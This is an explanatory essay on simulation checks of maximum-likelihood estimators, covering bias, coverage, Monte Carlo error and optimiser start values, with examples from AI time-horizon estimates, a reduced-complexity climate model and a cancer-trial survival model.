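# Simulation checks of maximum-likelihood estimators, and what they can certify for AI capability measurements

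## What the simulation check is and the terms it uses

In a simulation check, also called a parameter recovery study, an analyst tests a statistical method on artificial data. The analyst picks parameter values, generates many datasets from a model with those values, applies the method to each dataset, and compares the estimates with the chosen values. This is routine in applied statistics. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) found at least one simulation study in 199 of the 264 research articles in a 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* reviewed three psychology journals and found simulation studies in 100 of 321 articles.

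The same check is an obvious candidate for AI capability estimates reported with an interval. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the AI model would complete with a predicted probability of one half. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring such capabilities was becoming more difficult.

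Numbers like these come from a pipeline that fits a statistical model to test results and produces an estimate with an interval. Suppose a colleague proposes to validate the pipeline by running it on 1,000 simulated datasets whose correct answers are known. What would a good result establish?

### The steps

1. Fit the statistical model to the real test results and keep the estimates.
2. Treat those estimates as the truth. They are now the generating parameters.
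3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the model at those values, each the same size as the real one, with the same tasks and the same number of attempts.
4. Run the estimation program on every simulated dataset and store its estimate and its interval. One simulated dataset with its estimates is a replicate, or a path if the data unfold over time.
5. Compare the stored estimates and intervals with the generating parameters.

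Not all studies follow step 2. Of the 97 studies in Morris and colleagues' sample that simulated from a parametric model, 27 took their parameter values from data, one did so in part, and 69 did not. Using values from the real fit checks the pipeline at the reported estimate, but only at that point. If the true time horizon of Opus 4.6 were 60 hours, we would learn little from simulations at 12 hours about how the pipeline behaves at 60.

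*Gamma MLE Simulation Study*, a worked example in Python, runs the whole check in about a page of code for the gamma distribution, a model of positive quantities such as waiting times. It draws 1,000 samples at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 200 observations) and fits each one by a numerical search that starts from the sample's mean and variance. It then compares the average estimate with the true value, and the average reported standard error with the actual scatter of the estimates. Both pairs agree, and they agree more closely as the samples grow.

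### The vocabulary, on a test of 100 questions

An AI model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Assume that each answer is right with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability of that particular run of right and wrong answers is then

L(p) = p⁷⁰ (1 − p)³⁰.

This formula gives the probability of the data when p is fixed, and is called the likelihood when the data are fixed and p varies. *Tutorial* (Vella, 2018) stresses that the two readings differ in meaning although the symbols are identical. The observed answers are 8.7 times as probable at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.6. The maximum-likelihood estimator picks the value of p with the highest likelihood. Programs usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, 70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p), which peaks at the same p. Its slope, 70/p − 30/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.70, so the estimate equals the ordinary accuracy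 score.

If the true p is 0.7 and the AI model takes the test repeatedly, its score might be 66 one time and 73 another. The sampling distribution is the distribution of the estimate over all the datasets the model could produce. Everything the check measures is a feature of this distribution. In this example, the binomial formula gives the sampling distribution exactly, so no simulation is necessary.

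Bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and here it is zero. Spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across datasets, which here is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.0458, or 4.6 percentage points. The root mean square error, √(bias² + spread²), measures the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

A biased rule can have a smaller total error than an unbiased one. For example, an analyst might add two imaginary right answers and two imaginary wrong ones before dividing, and so report 72/104 instead of 70/100. At a true p of 0.7, this rule has a bias of −0.8 points and a spread of 4.4 points. Its root mean square error is 4.5 points, slightly better than the plain score's 4.6. A simulation check that measured only bias would rank the plain score higher, even though its total error is larger.

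With real data there is only one dataset, so nobody can observe the spread directly. The standard error estimates it from that dataset. The formula gives 0.0458 for the observed 0.70, and would give 0.0485 for a dataset with 62 right answers. The usual 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way from the estimate, here from 0.610 to 0.790. Coverage is the share of datasets in which the interval contains the true value. For a true p of 0.7, the interval contains the truth whenever the score is from 61 to 78. The binomial probabilities of those scores add up to 95.0%, so coverage matches the intended 95% in this case. Morris and colleagues attribute coverage below the intended level to bias, to standard errors that are too small or too variable, or to a sampling distribution that is not bell-shaped.

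The simulation check fixes the true value and records how the estimates vary. Coverage therefore measures how often the procedure succeeds at that true value, not how probable different true values are given an estimate. Morris and colleagues list confusing the two among the standard pitfalls. Even if estimates can average to the true value, the true values that could have produced a particular estimate need not average to that estimate.

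*Using Monte Carlo Simulation to Understand the Statistical Properties of Estimators*, a textbook section on financial returns, simulates 1,000 samples of 100 normally distributed returns with a true mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The estimated means average 0.0497, and their standard deviation is 0.0104, compared with a theoretical value of 0.0100. The 95% intervals contain the true mean in 93.1% of samples. The interval formula is exact here, so true coverage is 95% and the shortfall is Monte Carlo error, the uncertainty from running a finite number of replicates.

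### Fisher information and the best possible spread

A spread of 4.6 points is hard to judge without knowing what spread was achievable. The benchmark comes from Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the true value. A sharp peak means that nearby parameter values predict noticeably different data, and so that the data can tell them apart. For a single observation with log-likelihood ℓ(θ),

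I(θ) = −E[ d²ℓ/dθ² ],

where E is the average over the possible outcomes. For one question with success probability p this works out to 1/(p(1 − p)), or 4.76 at p = 0.7. Information from independent observations adds up, so 100 questions carry 476. As Vella points out, this is a property of the measurement scheme and its expected outcomes, and an experimenter can compute it before taking any data.

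Under mild smoothness conditions, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below 1/(n I(θ)), which is called the Cramér–Rao bound. For the test, the bound is 1/476 = 0.0021. Its square root is 0.0458, which is also the spread of the accuracy score. An estimator's efficiency is the bound divided by its variance, so the accuracy score has an efficiency of 1. An analyst who graded only the first 50 questions would also get an unbiased estimate, but with twice the variance and so an efficiency of one half. The rule with four imaginary answers has a spread of 4.4 points, below the 4.58 points set by the bound. This is possible because the rule is biased, and the bound in this form applies only to unbiased estimators.

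Few estimators are this well behaved. Logistic regression, the method behind METR's time horizons, gives estimates with some bias in small samples. The standard theoretical result is about large samples. Cowan's *Statistical Data Analysis* states that as the sample grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true value, its bias goes to zero, and its variance approaches the Cramér–Rao bound, which makes it "asymptotically efficient". For a sample of size n, √n (θ̂ − θ₀) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/I(θ₀), where θ̂ is the estimate and θ₀ is the true value.

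The conditions matter more than the formula, and most of them can fail in an AI evaluation. *Asymptotic Normality of MLE* (Nobel, 2023) sets out the conditions.

The data must be independent draws from the fitted model at some parameter value, so the model has to be correct.

The true value must lie in the interior of the permitted range. This excludes only accuracies of exactly 0 or 1, but accuracies near those limits can also cause problems. An AI model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. The estimate is then 1 and the standard error is 0, so the interval contains only the value 1 and misses the true accuracy. Coverage at that accuracy therefore cannot exceed 87%.

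Different parameter values must imply different distributions of data, a condition called identification. Many models of test questions don't meet this condition until the analyst fixes a scale, because one can stretch or shift all the abilities and difficulties together without changing any predicted probability.

The likelihood must also be smooth, with nonzero information in every direction. Nobel's counterexample is the uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown upper limit. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the limit is the largest observation. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n and follows an exponential distribution instead of a normal one.

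Finally, the sample must be large, but the theorem gives no minimum size. It is also not obvious what to count. METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, with typically eight attempts per task, so the n for one AI model might be around 1,800 attempts, 228 tasks or 79 families. One of the best reasons to run a simulation check is to test whether the large-sample formulas hold at the sample size one actually has.

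Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that some sequence of solutions to the likelihood equation (the points where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero) converges to the true parameter value. It does not guarantee that a given program will find those solutions, and Nobel adds that a sequence of maximum-likelihood estimates may in general fail to converge to the true value.

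### The estimator, the program and the model

"The method works" can therefore mean that the estimator is a good mathematical rule, that the program computes what the rule prescribes, or that the statistical model describes the real data. METR's time horizons are a useful case because there are public examples in which some of these three claims held and others did not.

In a note on how modelling assumptions affect its results, METR (2026) models the probability that an AI model succeeds at a task as an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Each AI model has a slope and a time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The estimator picks the time horizon and slope that maximise a weighted log-likelihood, in which tasks from large families count for less. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observe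 that without the weights the estimator would be exactly maximum likelihood for independent attempts.

Until early March 2026, the code departed from the published formula by maximising ten times the log-likelihood minus the square of the slope. This penalty made every fitted curve a little too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. A simulation check should have caught the error, provided the analyst ran the production code on the simulated data. The refitted slopes would have averaged below the generating slope, whereas plain maximum likelihood in logistic regression tends to give slopes that are too steep. An analyst who wrote new code from the published formula for the check would have validated the formula and missed the error.

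The starting point of the numerical search also matters, because a search that begins at the parameters used to generate the data has an advantage no real analysis can have. Morris and colleagues warn against confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the estimator.

Misspecification is a difference between the process that produced the real data and the fitted model. For example, the logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, yet AI models occasionally fail them. When METR altered the record of Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered performance was strictly better than the real one. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. No number of datasets simulated from the logistic curve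 would reveal this, because easy tasks fail in those datasets only as often as the curve implies. The assumption that attempts are independent is also in doubt. Nguyen and Fithian call it "certainly wrong", though they add that the success curves need not be wrong as a result.

### The evaluation statistics

An evaluation statistic is a number that somebody computes from AI test results and reports as a measure of capability. Five kinds are in wide use:

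- An accuracy score is the share of benchmark questions that an AI model answers correctly.
- A head-to-head rating is a number for each AI model, fitted so that the difference between two ratings predicts which one wins a comparison.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
- An item response ability is the position of an AI model on a scale that the analyst estimates jointly with the difficulty, and sometimes other properties, of each question.
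- A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response methods, and Nguyen and Fithian note that it gives up interpretable units in return.

Only the accuracy score has a formula you can work out by hand. The others generally require a numerical search, so the program that computes them can fail even when the rule is sound.

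## What 1,000 simulated datasets can measure

A simulation check with 1,000 replicates is an experiment with a sample size of 1,000. If the analyst repeated it with new random numbers, the estimated bias, spread and coverage would change slightly. Monte Carlo error measures this variation, and the analyst can compute it from the original 1,000 replicates.

### The error in each measure

Morris and colleagues give a formula for each measure. Let n be the number of replicates and SD the standard deviation of the estimates across them. The Monte Carlo standard errors are

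- for bias, SD / √n
- for spread, SD / √(2(n − 1))
- for coverage, √(c(1 − c) / n), where c is the coverage.

The bias formula is the usual standard error of an average, because bias is an average minus a known constant. The spread formula assumes normally distributed estimates. A variance computed from n normal values has a relative error of √(2/(n − 1)), and the spread, its square root, has about half that. Efficiency is the theoretical bound divided by the variance, so it has about the same relative error as the variance. Each interval either contains the true value or misses it, so the coverage formula is the same as for an accuracy score, with replicates in place of questions.

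| Replicates | Bias (% of the SD) | Spread (% of the SD) | 95% coverage (points) | Efficiency near 100% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

These are standard errors, so a 95% range extends about twice as far in each direction. If an interval's true coverage is exactly 95%, its measured coverage will lie between about 93.6% and 96.4% in 95% of studies with 1,000 replicates, so a measured 94% is no evidence of a fault. A study of this size can also miss real faults. The measured coverage would fall below that range about four times in five if the true coverage were 93%, but only about one time in three if it were 94%.

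How many replicates would be enough depends on what "within half a point" means. Morris and colleagues calculate that a standard error of 0.5 points takes 1,900 replicates when coverage is 95%. To bring the whole 95% range within 0.5 points either way, the analyst needs

n = 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 7,300.

Poor coverage is harder to measure than good coverage. At 50%, the worst case, even the standard error of 0.5 points takes 10,000 replicates.

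A single simulation run can mislead. In the textbook simulation of financial returns, the 95% intervals contained the true mean in 93.1% of 1,000 samples. That is 2.8 Monte Carlo errors below 95%, a deviation that should occur in fewer than one run in a hundred. An analyst who did not know that the interval formula is exact would have concluded that the intervals were too short. The same run also overstated the spread of the estimates by about 4%. When estimates happen to scatter more widely, their intervals miss the true mean more often, which accounts for about half of the shortfall in coverage. Two warning signs from the same replicates can therefore result from the same chance variation.

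Bias is usually easier to detect. On the 100-question test, the rule that adds two imaginary right answers and two wrong ones has a bias of −0.8 points. With 1,000 replicates, the Monte Carlo error of the estimated bias is 0.14 points, so the check would easily detect it. The check could not reliably show that the rule has a smaller total error than the plain score, because their root mean square errors differ by only 2.4%. If each score were tested on its own 1,000 simulated datasets, the difference in mean square error would typically be 0.8 times its Monte Carlo error.

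Morris and colleagues recommend applying competing methods to the same simulated datasets, so that an unusual dataset affects them all in the same way. With this change, the difference between the two rules grows from 0.8 to more than four Monte Carlo errors, still with 1,000 datasets. A check can therefore have too few datasets to measure one estimator's total error precisely but enough to rank two estimators.

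A simulation of 1,000 datasets can easily miss rare failures. If a program fails on one dataset in 1,000 on average, there is a 37% chance that the simulation contains no failures, and a run without failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Morris and colleagues advise counting any failures before computing anything else, because the datasets on which a program fails are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose it fails on exactly the datasets that would have given the highest 1% of estimates. Dropping them lowers the average by 2.7% of the SD, nearly as much as the Monte Carlo error. If the highest 5% are missing, the average falls by 11% of the SD, and the analyst mistakes the effect of the failures for bias in the estimator.

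Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies and found that 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. The most common numbers of replicates were 500 and 1,000, and only four of the 87 studies that stated a number gave a reason for it. One of those reasons was that a large number of replicates reduces errors, which doesn't justify any particular number. Only one study explicitly derived a Monte Carlo error.

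Some newer papers justify their number of replicates. *Model-based standardization using multiple imputation* reports that with 1,000 simulations, the Monte Carlo standard error of coverage is 0.69 percentage points when coverage is 95%, and at most 1.58 points at any coverage. It argues that this is precise enough. *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers* sets a target of 0.005 for the Monte Carlo standard error of bias. Using the largest standard deviation from an earlier study, 0.096, it calculates that it needs (0.096/0.005)² ≈ 369 replicates, and rounds up to 500 because it compares methods whose spread nobody had measured. Whether 1,000 replicates are enough therefore depends on the error a study needs to detect. They are plenty for a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation but too few for a one-point error in coverage.

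### Efficiency in an optical measurement

Vella's tutorial contains a simulation large enough to measure efficiency, and simple enough to check by hand. Light falls on a row of nine pixels, and its brightness changes steadily from one end of the row to the other. A parameter p₁, between −1 and 1, sets how steep the change is. At p₁ = 0 all pixels are equally bright, and at p₁ = 1 the first pixel is dark. A photon lands on pixel i with probability

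P(i) = (1/9) × (1 + p₁(i − 5)/4).

One photon carries Fisher information of

J(p₁) = (1/36) × Σ (i − 5)² / (4 + (i − 5)p₁),

where the sum runs over the nine pixels. At p₁ = 0.63, a measurement of 100 photons carries 60.5 units of information, so no unbiased estimator can have a spread below 1/√60.5 = 0.1285.

Vella simulated 50,000 such measurements, and the maximum-likelihood estimates had a spread of 0.1303. The efficiency is (0.1285/0.1303)², or about 97%. The Monte Carlo error of this figure is 0.6 percentage points, so the shortfall from the bound is a little over four Monte Carlo errors and is real. The large-sample theorem guarantees full efficiency only as the number of photons grows, and 100 photons are evidently not quite enough.

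With 1,000 replicates, the same measured efficiency of 97% would have a 95% range of about 89% to 106%, so the analyst could not tell this estimator from one that is 100% efficient. An unbiased estimator's true efficiency cannot exceed 100%, but its measured efficiency can by chance. The analyst would need about 10,000 replicates for the 3-point gap to equal two Monte Carlo standard errors, and about 20,000 to detect it 80% of the time.

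Few users would need to distinguish an efficiency of 97% from full efficiency, since the typical error at 97% is only 1.4% larger than the minimum. Vella reasonably describes the simulation and the theory as in close agreement. A check with 1,000 replicates could not certify full efficiency, but it could rule out an efficiency as low as 80%, a shortfall that is more likely to matter.

### Results hold only near the values simulated

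Vella also ran the simulation at p₁ = 0. The spread there was 0.1554, about 19% larger than at 0.63, and the bound was 0.1549. The efficiency was 99.4%, one Monte Carlo error below 100%, so even 50,000 trials do not show a shortfall. An analyst who simulated only at 0.63 and used that spread as the standard error everywhere would understate the uncertainty at p₁ = 0 by about a sixth.

The difference matters more near the edge of the permitted range. At p₁ = 0.9, the formula for J gives a bound of 0.082, roughly half the bound at zero. But the darkest pixel would receive an average of only 1.1 photons out of 100, and none in about a third of measurements. In most of those, the estimate would be exactly 1, the limit. The estimates would no longer have a bell-shaped distribution, so intervals that assume one would be unreliable. Neither simulation shows this, although both used the same estimator,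 detector and number of photons.

Results also depend on the design of the measurement. In another example, Vella makes the brightness one-ninth as sensitive to p₁. The expected error at p₁ = 0 is then nine times as large, even though the estimator is still maximum likelihood. With 100 photons the error is 1.39, which is more than the distance from the middle of the range of interest to its edge. Good performance with one instrument, or one set of test questions, does not transfer to another that carries less information.

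### A climate model fitted to 64 years

In most applications the bound is harder to calculate, and the simulation is the main evidence that the estimator works. *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections* (Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman, 2024) estimates a model that runs from carbon dioxide emissions to temperature. Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which determines how much extra heat the Earth retains, and that heat warms the surface and the deep ocean. The data are seven yearly series from 1959 to 2022, with only 64 observations each, and the preferred version of the model has 31 parameters.

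One equation describes the warming of the surface, Tₘ:

Hₘ × dTₘ/dt = F − λTₘ − γ(Tₘ − T_d).

Here F is the extra heat arriving, T_d is the warming of the deep ocean, Hₘ is the heat capacity of the air and upper ocean, and γ sets how fast heat passes into the deep ocean. The feedback parameter λ is the additional heat that the Earth radiates to space for each degree of surface warming. If λ is large, a small rise in temperature restores the balance.

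Bennedsen and colleagues kept the historical emissions and the other outside influences fixed, drew random errors from the model to generate 1,000 artificial 64-year climate records, and maximised the likelihood for each. They computed the likelihood with the extended Kalman filter, which predicts each year's data from the years before and scores the prediction errors. According to the preprint, the generating parameters were the estimates from the real data, but the numbers differ slightly. λ is 1.44 in the simulation and 1.42 in the reported fit, a small gap compared with what the simulation found.

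The table shows the July 2024 preprint's results for the parameters that govern temperature, with the bias also given in units of Monte Carlo error.

| Parameter | True value | Average estimate | Spread | Bias in Monte Carlo errors | Standard error in the real fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback λ | 1.44 | 2.21 | 1.25 | +19 | 0.51 |
| Heat exchange γ | 1.44 | 1.24 | 0.64 | −10 | 0.58 |
| Heat capacity, upper ocean | 8.97 | 8.23 | 2.81 | −8 | 2.44 |
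| Heat capacity, deep ocean | 265.88 | 265.81 | 0.25 | −9 | 0.41 |
| Surface temperature offset | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | +20 | 0.41 |
| Deep-ocean temperature offset | 0.05 | 0.11 | 15.78 | +0.1 | 0.36 |

For λ, the bias is 2.21 − 1.44 = 0.77, or 53% of the true value. This is about 19 times its Monte Carlo error of 1.25/√1000 = 0.040, so random variation in the simulation cannot explain it. The root mean square error is √(0.77² + 1.25²) = 1.47, slightly larger than the true value.

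Both comparisons are necessary because the number of Monte Carlo errors in a bias measures how certain the bias is, not how much it matters. The deep ocean's heat capacity has a bias of nine Monte Carlo errors, but its average estimate is wrong by only 0.03%. Yet Bennedsen and colleagues name the two heat capacities in their discussion of small-sample bias and do not mention λ.

The bias likely arises because 64 years of data cannot fully separate λ from the surface temperature offset, which links temperatures measured against a late nineteenth-century baseline to warming since 1750. A higher λ implies less warming, but a higher offset makes up the difference, so a higher pair of values can fit the temperature record about as well as a lower pair. Consistent with this, both parameters come out too high on average.

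In the last row of the table, the offset for the deep ocean has a spread of 15.78, about 44 times its standard error in the real fit. Two estimates out of 1,000, one about 350 too high and the other about 350 too low, would be enough to produce that spread. Such estimates could arise because the likelihood is nearly flat in some datasets, or because the numerical search ended in the wrong place, which depends partly on where it started. If so few replicates determine the spread, the formula for its Monte Carlo error no longer applies. In this two-replicate example, the relative error would be around 35% instead of 2.2%. A plot of the individual estimates would show whether a few extreme ones caused the spread, and Morris and colleagues advise making one before computing any summary. They cite an unbiased procedure whose estimates formed two clusters, one on each side of the true value, with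 almost none near it.

### Two measures of the same uncertainty

The standard error of λ from the 1959–2022 data is 0.51, but the spread of its estimates across simulated datasets is 1.25, almost two and a half times as large. For the heat exchange parameter and the upper ocean's heat capacity, the two measures of uncertainty agree to within about 15%.

This comparison isn't quite fair because the standard error comes from a single dataset and may be low by chance. Morris and colleagues show how much that can matter. They simulated 30,000 samples of 30 normal observations, and the 95% intervals contained the true mean 95.0% of the time. Coverage was 91.5% among the third of samples with the smallest standard errors and 98.0% among the third with the largest. In the climate model, the standard error may also be larger in datasets that give a larger λ. The right comparison would be between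 the spread and the standard errors from all 1,000 replicates, but the simulation table contains only averages and standard deviations of the estimates.

If the λ estimates were normally distributed and every replicate reported a standard error of 0.51, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 50% of the time. To separate the effect of bias from that of interval width, Morris and colleagues suggest computing how often the interval contains the average estimate instead of the true value. Under the same assumptions, that figure is about 58%, so most of the shortfall would come from intervals that are too narrow and the rest from bias. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so the true coverage could be well above 50%. But the gap from 95% is large enough that somebody should measure the coverage, and the 1,000 fits that Bennedsen and colleagues already ran would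 be enough to do so.

They call the method's properties "adequate" for this design and these parameter values, which is fair for the carbon part of the model but too generous for λ. The coefficient that links carbon dioxide to heat, for example, has a true value of 5.58, an average estimate of 5.58 and a spread of 0.01. They acknowledge that the temperature parameters are harder to estimate, but they still call the properties adequate for all the parameters at once. Estimates of λ are on average 53% too high, with a spread nearly as large as the true value, which is not adequate for a parameter that the same preprint uses to derive a headline climate result.

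The model might still produce acceptable temperature projections, because errors in one parameter can partly cancel errors in another. Testing this would require checking the projections themselves. One reason to do so is that parameter uncertainty contributes by far the most to the uncertainty in projected warming, according to *A New Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model*, an earlier conference abstract (Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman, 2022). If the parameter intervals are too narrow, the bands around the projections probably are too.

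### Climate sensitivity needs its own simulation

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) explains that it is inversely proportional to the strength of the feedback, λ. Bennedsen and colleagues divide the extra heat from a doubling, 3.93 watts per square metre, by their estimate of λ and get 2.78 °C, with a standard error of 1.03 °C.

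When a parameter is converted to another form, its maximum-likelihood estimate can be converted the same way, which Vella counts among the method's advantages. With the 3.93 held fixed, the most likely sensitivity is therefore 3.93 divided by the most likely λ. The bias, spread and coverage measured for λ can't be converted to those for sensitivity this way. The λ used to generate the data gives a true sensitivity of 3.93/1.44 = 2.73 °C. Dividing by the average estimate of λ gives 3.93/2.21 = 1.78 °C, but this is not the average estimated sensitivity, because low values of λ raise the ratio more than high values reduce it.

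The published average and spread of λ are not enough to determine the bias in the average sensitivity. If the λ estimates followed a lognormal distribution with an average of 2.21 and a spread of 1.25, the average sensitivity would be 2.35 °C, a bias of −0.38 °C. A gamma distribution with the same average and spread would give 2.61 °C, a bias of −0.12 °C. A single replicate with λ = 0.01 would imply a sensitivity of 393 °C and raise the average of 1,000 replicates by almost 0.4 °C, so the median is a safer summary than the average for a ratio like this.

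Intervals change even more. The standard error of 1.03 comes from the delta method, which treats 3.93/λ as a straight line near the estimate. The resulting 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.8 °C. If we instead take the 95% interval for λ, from 0.42 to 2.42, and convert its ends, we get 1.6 to 9.3 °C. Both start from the same estimate and the same standard error for λ, and they disagree by a factor of almost two on the upper limit, which is the number that matters most for the risk of severe warming. (The second interval ignores the uncertainty in the 3.93, which contributes little.)

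A simulation could compare the two intervals without any additional fits. The analyst would compute 3.93/λ and both intervals in each of the 1,000 stored replicates, then count how often each interval contains 2.73.

The estimate of 2.78 °C falls within the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C, as Bennedsen and colleagues point out. But this one agreement is not a reason to trust the estimator, because an estimator with this much bias and spread can still land near the accepted value. If λ really is 1.44, then under the two distributions above, only a fifth to a quarter of simulated records would give a sensitivity inside that range.

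The same problem arises in AI evaluation. If one writes METR's success curve as an intercept minus a slope times the logarithm of task length, the logarithm of the time horizon is the intercept divided by the slope. Showing that the estimates of both coefficients are nearly unbiased does not show that the estimate of the time horizon is.

### Why subtracting the bias is only approximate

Subtracting a bias measured by simulation from the real estimate can give an implausible result. For λ, the corrected estimate would be 1.42 − 0.77 = 0.65, which would put the climate sensitivity at 6.0 °C, far above the accepted range.

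But 0.77 is the bias when the true value is 1.44. If the true value is 0.65, the correction should use the bias at 0.65, which nobody has simulated. One could equally assume that the estimates are always 53% too high, which gives a corrected λ of 1.42/1.53 = 0.93 and a sensitivity of 4.2 °C. A simulation at one true value is consistent with both a constant bias and a proportional one.

To correct the bias, the analyst needs to estimate how the average estimate varies with the true λ, then find the true value at which that average equals 1.42. Simulating at λ = 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 as well as 1.44 would give a rough version of that curve and require 3,000 more fits. More replicates at 1.44 alone would not help, because with 1,000 of them the Monte Carlo error of the bias is only 0.04, while the two corrected values of λ differ by 0.28. Even with the exact curve, the correction would remove only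 the bias. The estimate would still come from a single 64-year record, and most of its total error comes from the spread of estimates across such records.

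## Starting the optimiser at the true parameters

Most estimation programs maximise the likelihood step by step. The optimiser starts at some parameter value, finds a direction that increases the likelihood, takes a step, and repeats until further steps gain almost nothing. With real data, the analyst can start at a fixed number, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or at a rough estimate from the data. In a simulation check, the analyst can also start at the true parameters used to generate the data.

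Starting there is fast. Near its maximum the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola,

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ) ≈ (θ̂ − θ)² / (2 SD²),

where SD is the spread of θ̂. At the true value θ₀ the squared error averages SD², so the search begins on average only half a unit of log-likelihood below the top for each parameter. With five parameters that is 2.5 units, while a practical start can be hundreds of units down. Over 1,000 datasets the saving is large, and fewer runs crash.

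An optimiser started at the true parameters often stops at a value closer to them than the maximum-likelihood estimate is. This undermines the argument of principle for starting there, which is that a study of an estimator should not attribute a particular optimiser's failures to the estimator. That argument would be sound if the optimiser always reached the maximum-likelihood estimate from the true parameters.

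### Searches that stop too early

Suppose the search stops when a fraction r of the distance to the maximum remains. If it began at the truth, it returns

θ̂ − r(θ̂ − θ₀) = θ₀ + (1 − r)(θ̂ − θ₀).

Every error is multiplied by 1 − r, and so are the bias and the spread. With r = 0.3, the apparent spread is 70% of the real one. The program computes its standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is about the same at the reported estimate as at θ̂, so the interval keeps its proper width. The interval then contains θ₀ whenever 0.7 × |θ̂ − θ₀| is below 1.96 SD, or equivalently |θ̂ − θ₀| is below 2.8 SD, which happens in 99.5% of datasets.

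From a practical start s, the search returns

θ₀ + (1 − r)(θ̂ − θ₀) + r(s − θ₀).

The last term is an extra error that pulls the estimate toward the optimiser's starting point. It vanishes only if s = θ₀. The table compares starting at the true parameters with starting at a fixed point five SDs away from them.

| Fraction of distance left | Spread, from the truth | Coverage, from the truth | Bias, from 5 SD away | Coverage, from 5 SD away |
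|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 97.1% | 0.5 SD | 94.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 99.5% | 1.5 SD | 74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.99% | 2.5 SD | 14% |

A careful reader might notice the problem from the truth-started results. A spread of 70% of the theoretical minimum implies an efficiency of 204%, which is impossible for an unbiased estimator and too far above 100% to be Monte Carlo error. But a separate fault in the estimator can hide the problem. If the estimator's real spread is 1.4 times the theoretical minimum, its efficiency is 51%, but the shrinkage makes it appear to be 104%, within one Monte Carlo error of perfect. Similarly, if the standard errors are 30% too small, the real coverage is 83%, but the shrunken estimates show a coverage of exactly 95%.

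Ordinary stopping rules can produce this result when the algorithm is slow. Suppose each iteration closes 1% of the remaining distance to the maximum and the log-likelihood is about −10,000. The program stops when an iteration improves the log-likelihood by less than one part in a million, or 0.01 units. By the parabola formula, that happens once the search is within about one SD of the maximum. In 68% of datasets the true value is that close to the maximum, so the program stops after one iteration and returns almost exactly the true value. Over all datasets, the apparent spread is 39% of the real one and the apparent coverage is 99.7%. If the search starts ten SDs away, it stops one SD short of the maximum every time. The spread is correct, but the bias is one SD and coverage is 83%.

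Starting from an estimate computed from the data distorts the results less than starting at the true parameters. Suppose the maximum-likelihood estimate is fully efficient and the starting estimate is unbiased but has twice the spread. If the optimiser stops with 30% of the distance to the maximum-likelihood estimate remaining, the result is still unbiased, and its spread is 13% larger than that of the maximum-likelihood estimate. If it had started at the true parameters, the spread would be 30% smaller.

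Sunami and Hattori (2024), in *Semiparametric Piecewise Accelerated Failure Time Model*, measured how much the optimiser's starting values can affect the estimates. Their model describes cancer trials in which immunotherapy begins to work only after a lag. They simulated 500 trials of 800 patients each, with a true lag of 2.5, and fitted the model to each trial six times, starting all four parameters at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The true values lay between 1.5 and 2.5, so the start at 2 was close to them. The bias in the estimated lag was −0.016 when starting at 2, −0.054 when starting at 1, and −0.117 when starting at 0, about seven times as large as when starting at 2.

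Moving the starting value from 0 to 2 changed the average estimate by 0.10. This would happen if every search stopped with 5% of the distance to the maximum left, or if one search in twenty never left its starting value. The program also computes a smoothing constant from the starting values, so they affect which function it maximises.

Their remedy is to restart the search from its own result and recompute the constant. After three rounds, the bias was between −0.012 and −0.022 for searches that started at 0, 3 and 4. For searches that started at 5, it was still +0.142, falling to +0.059 after a fourth round.

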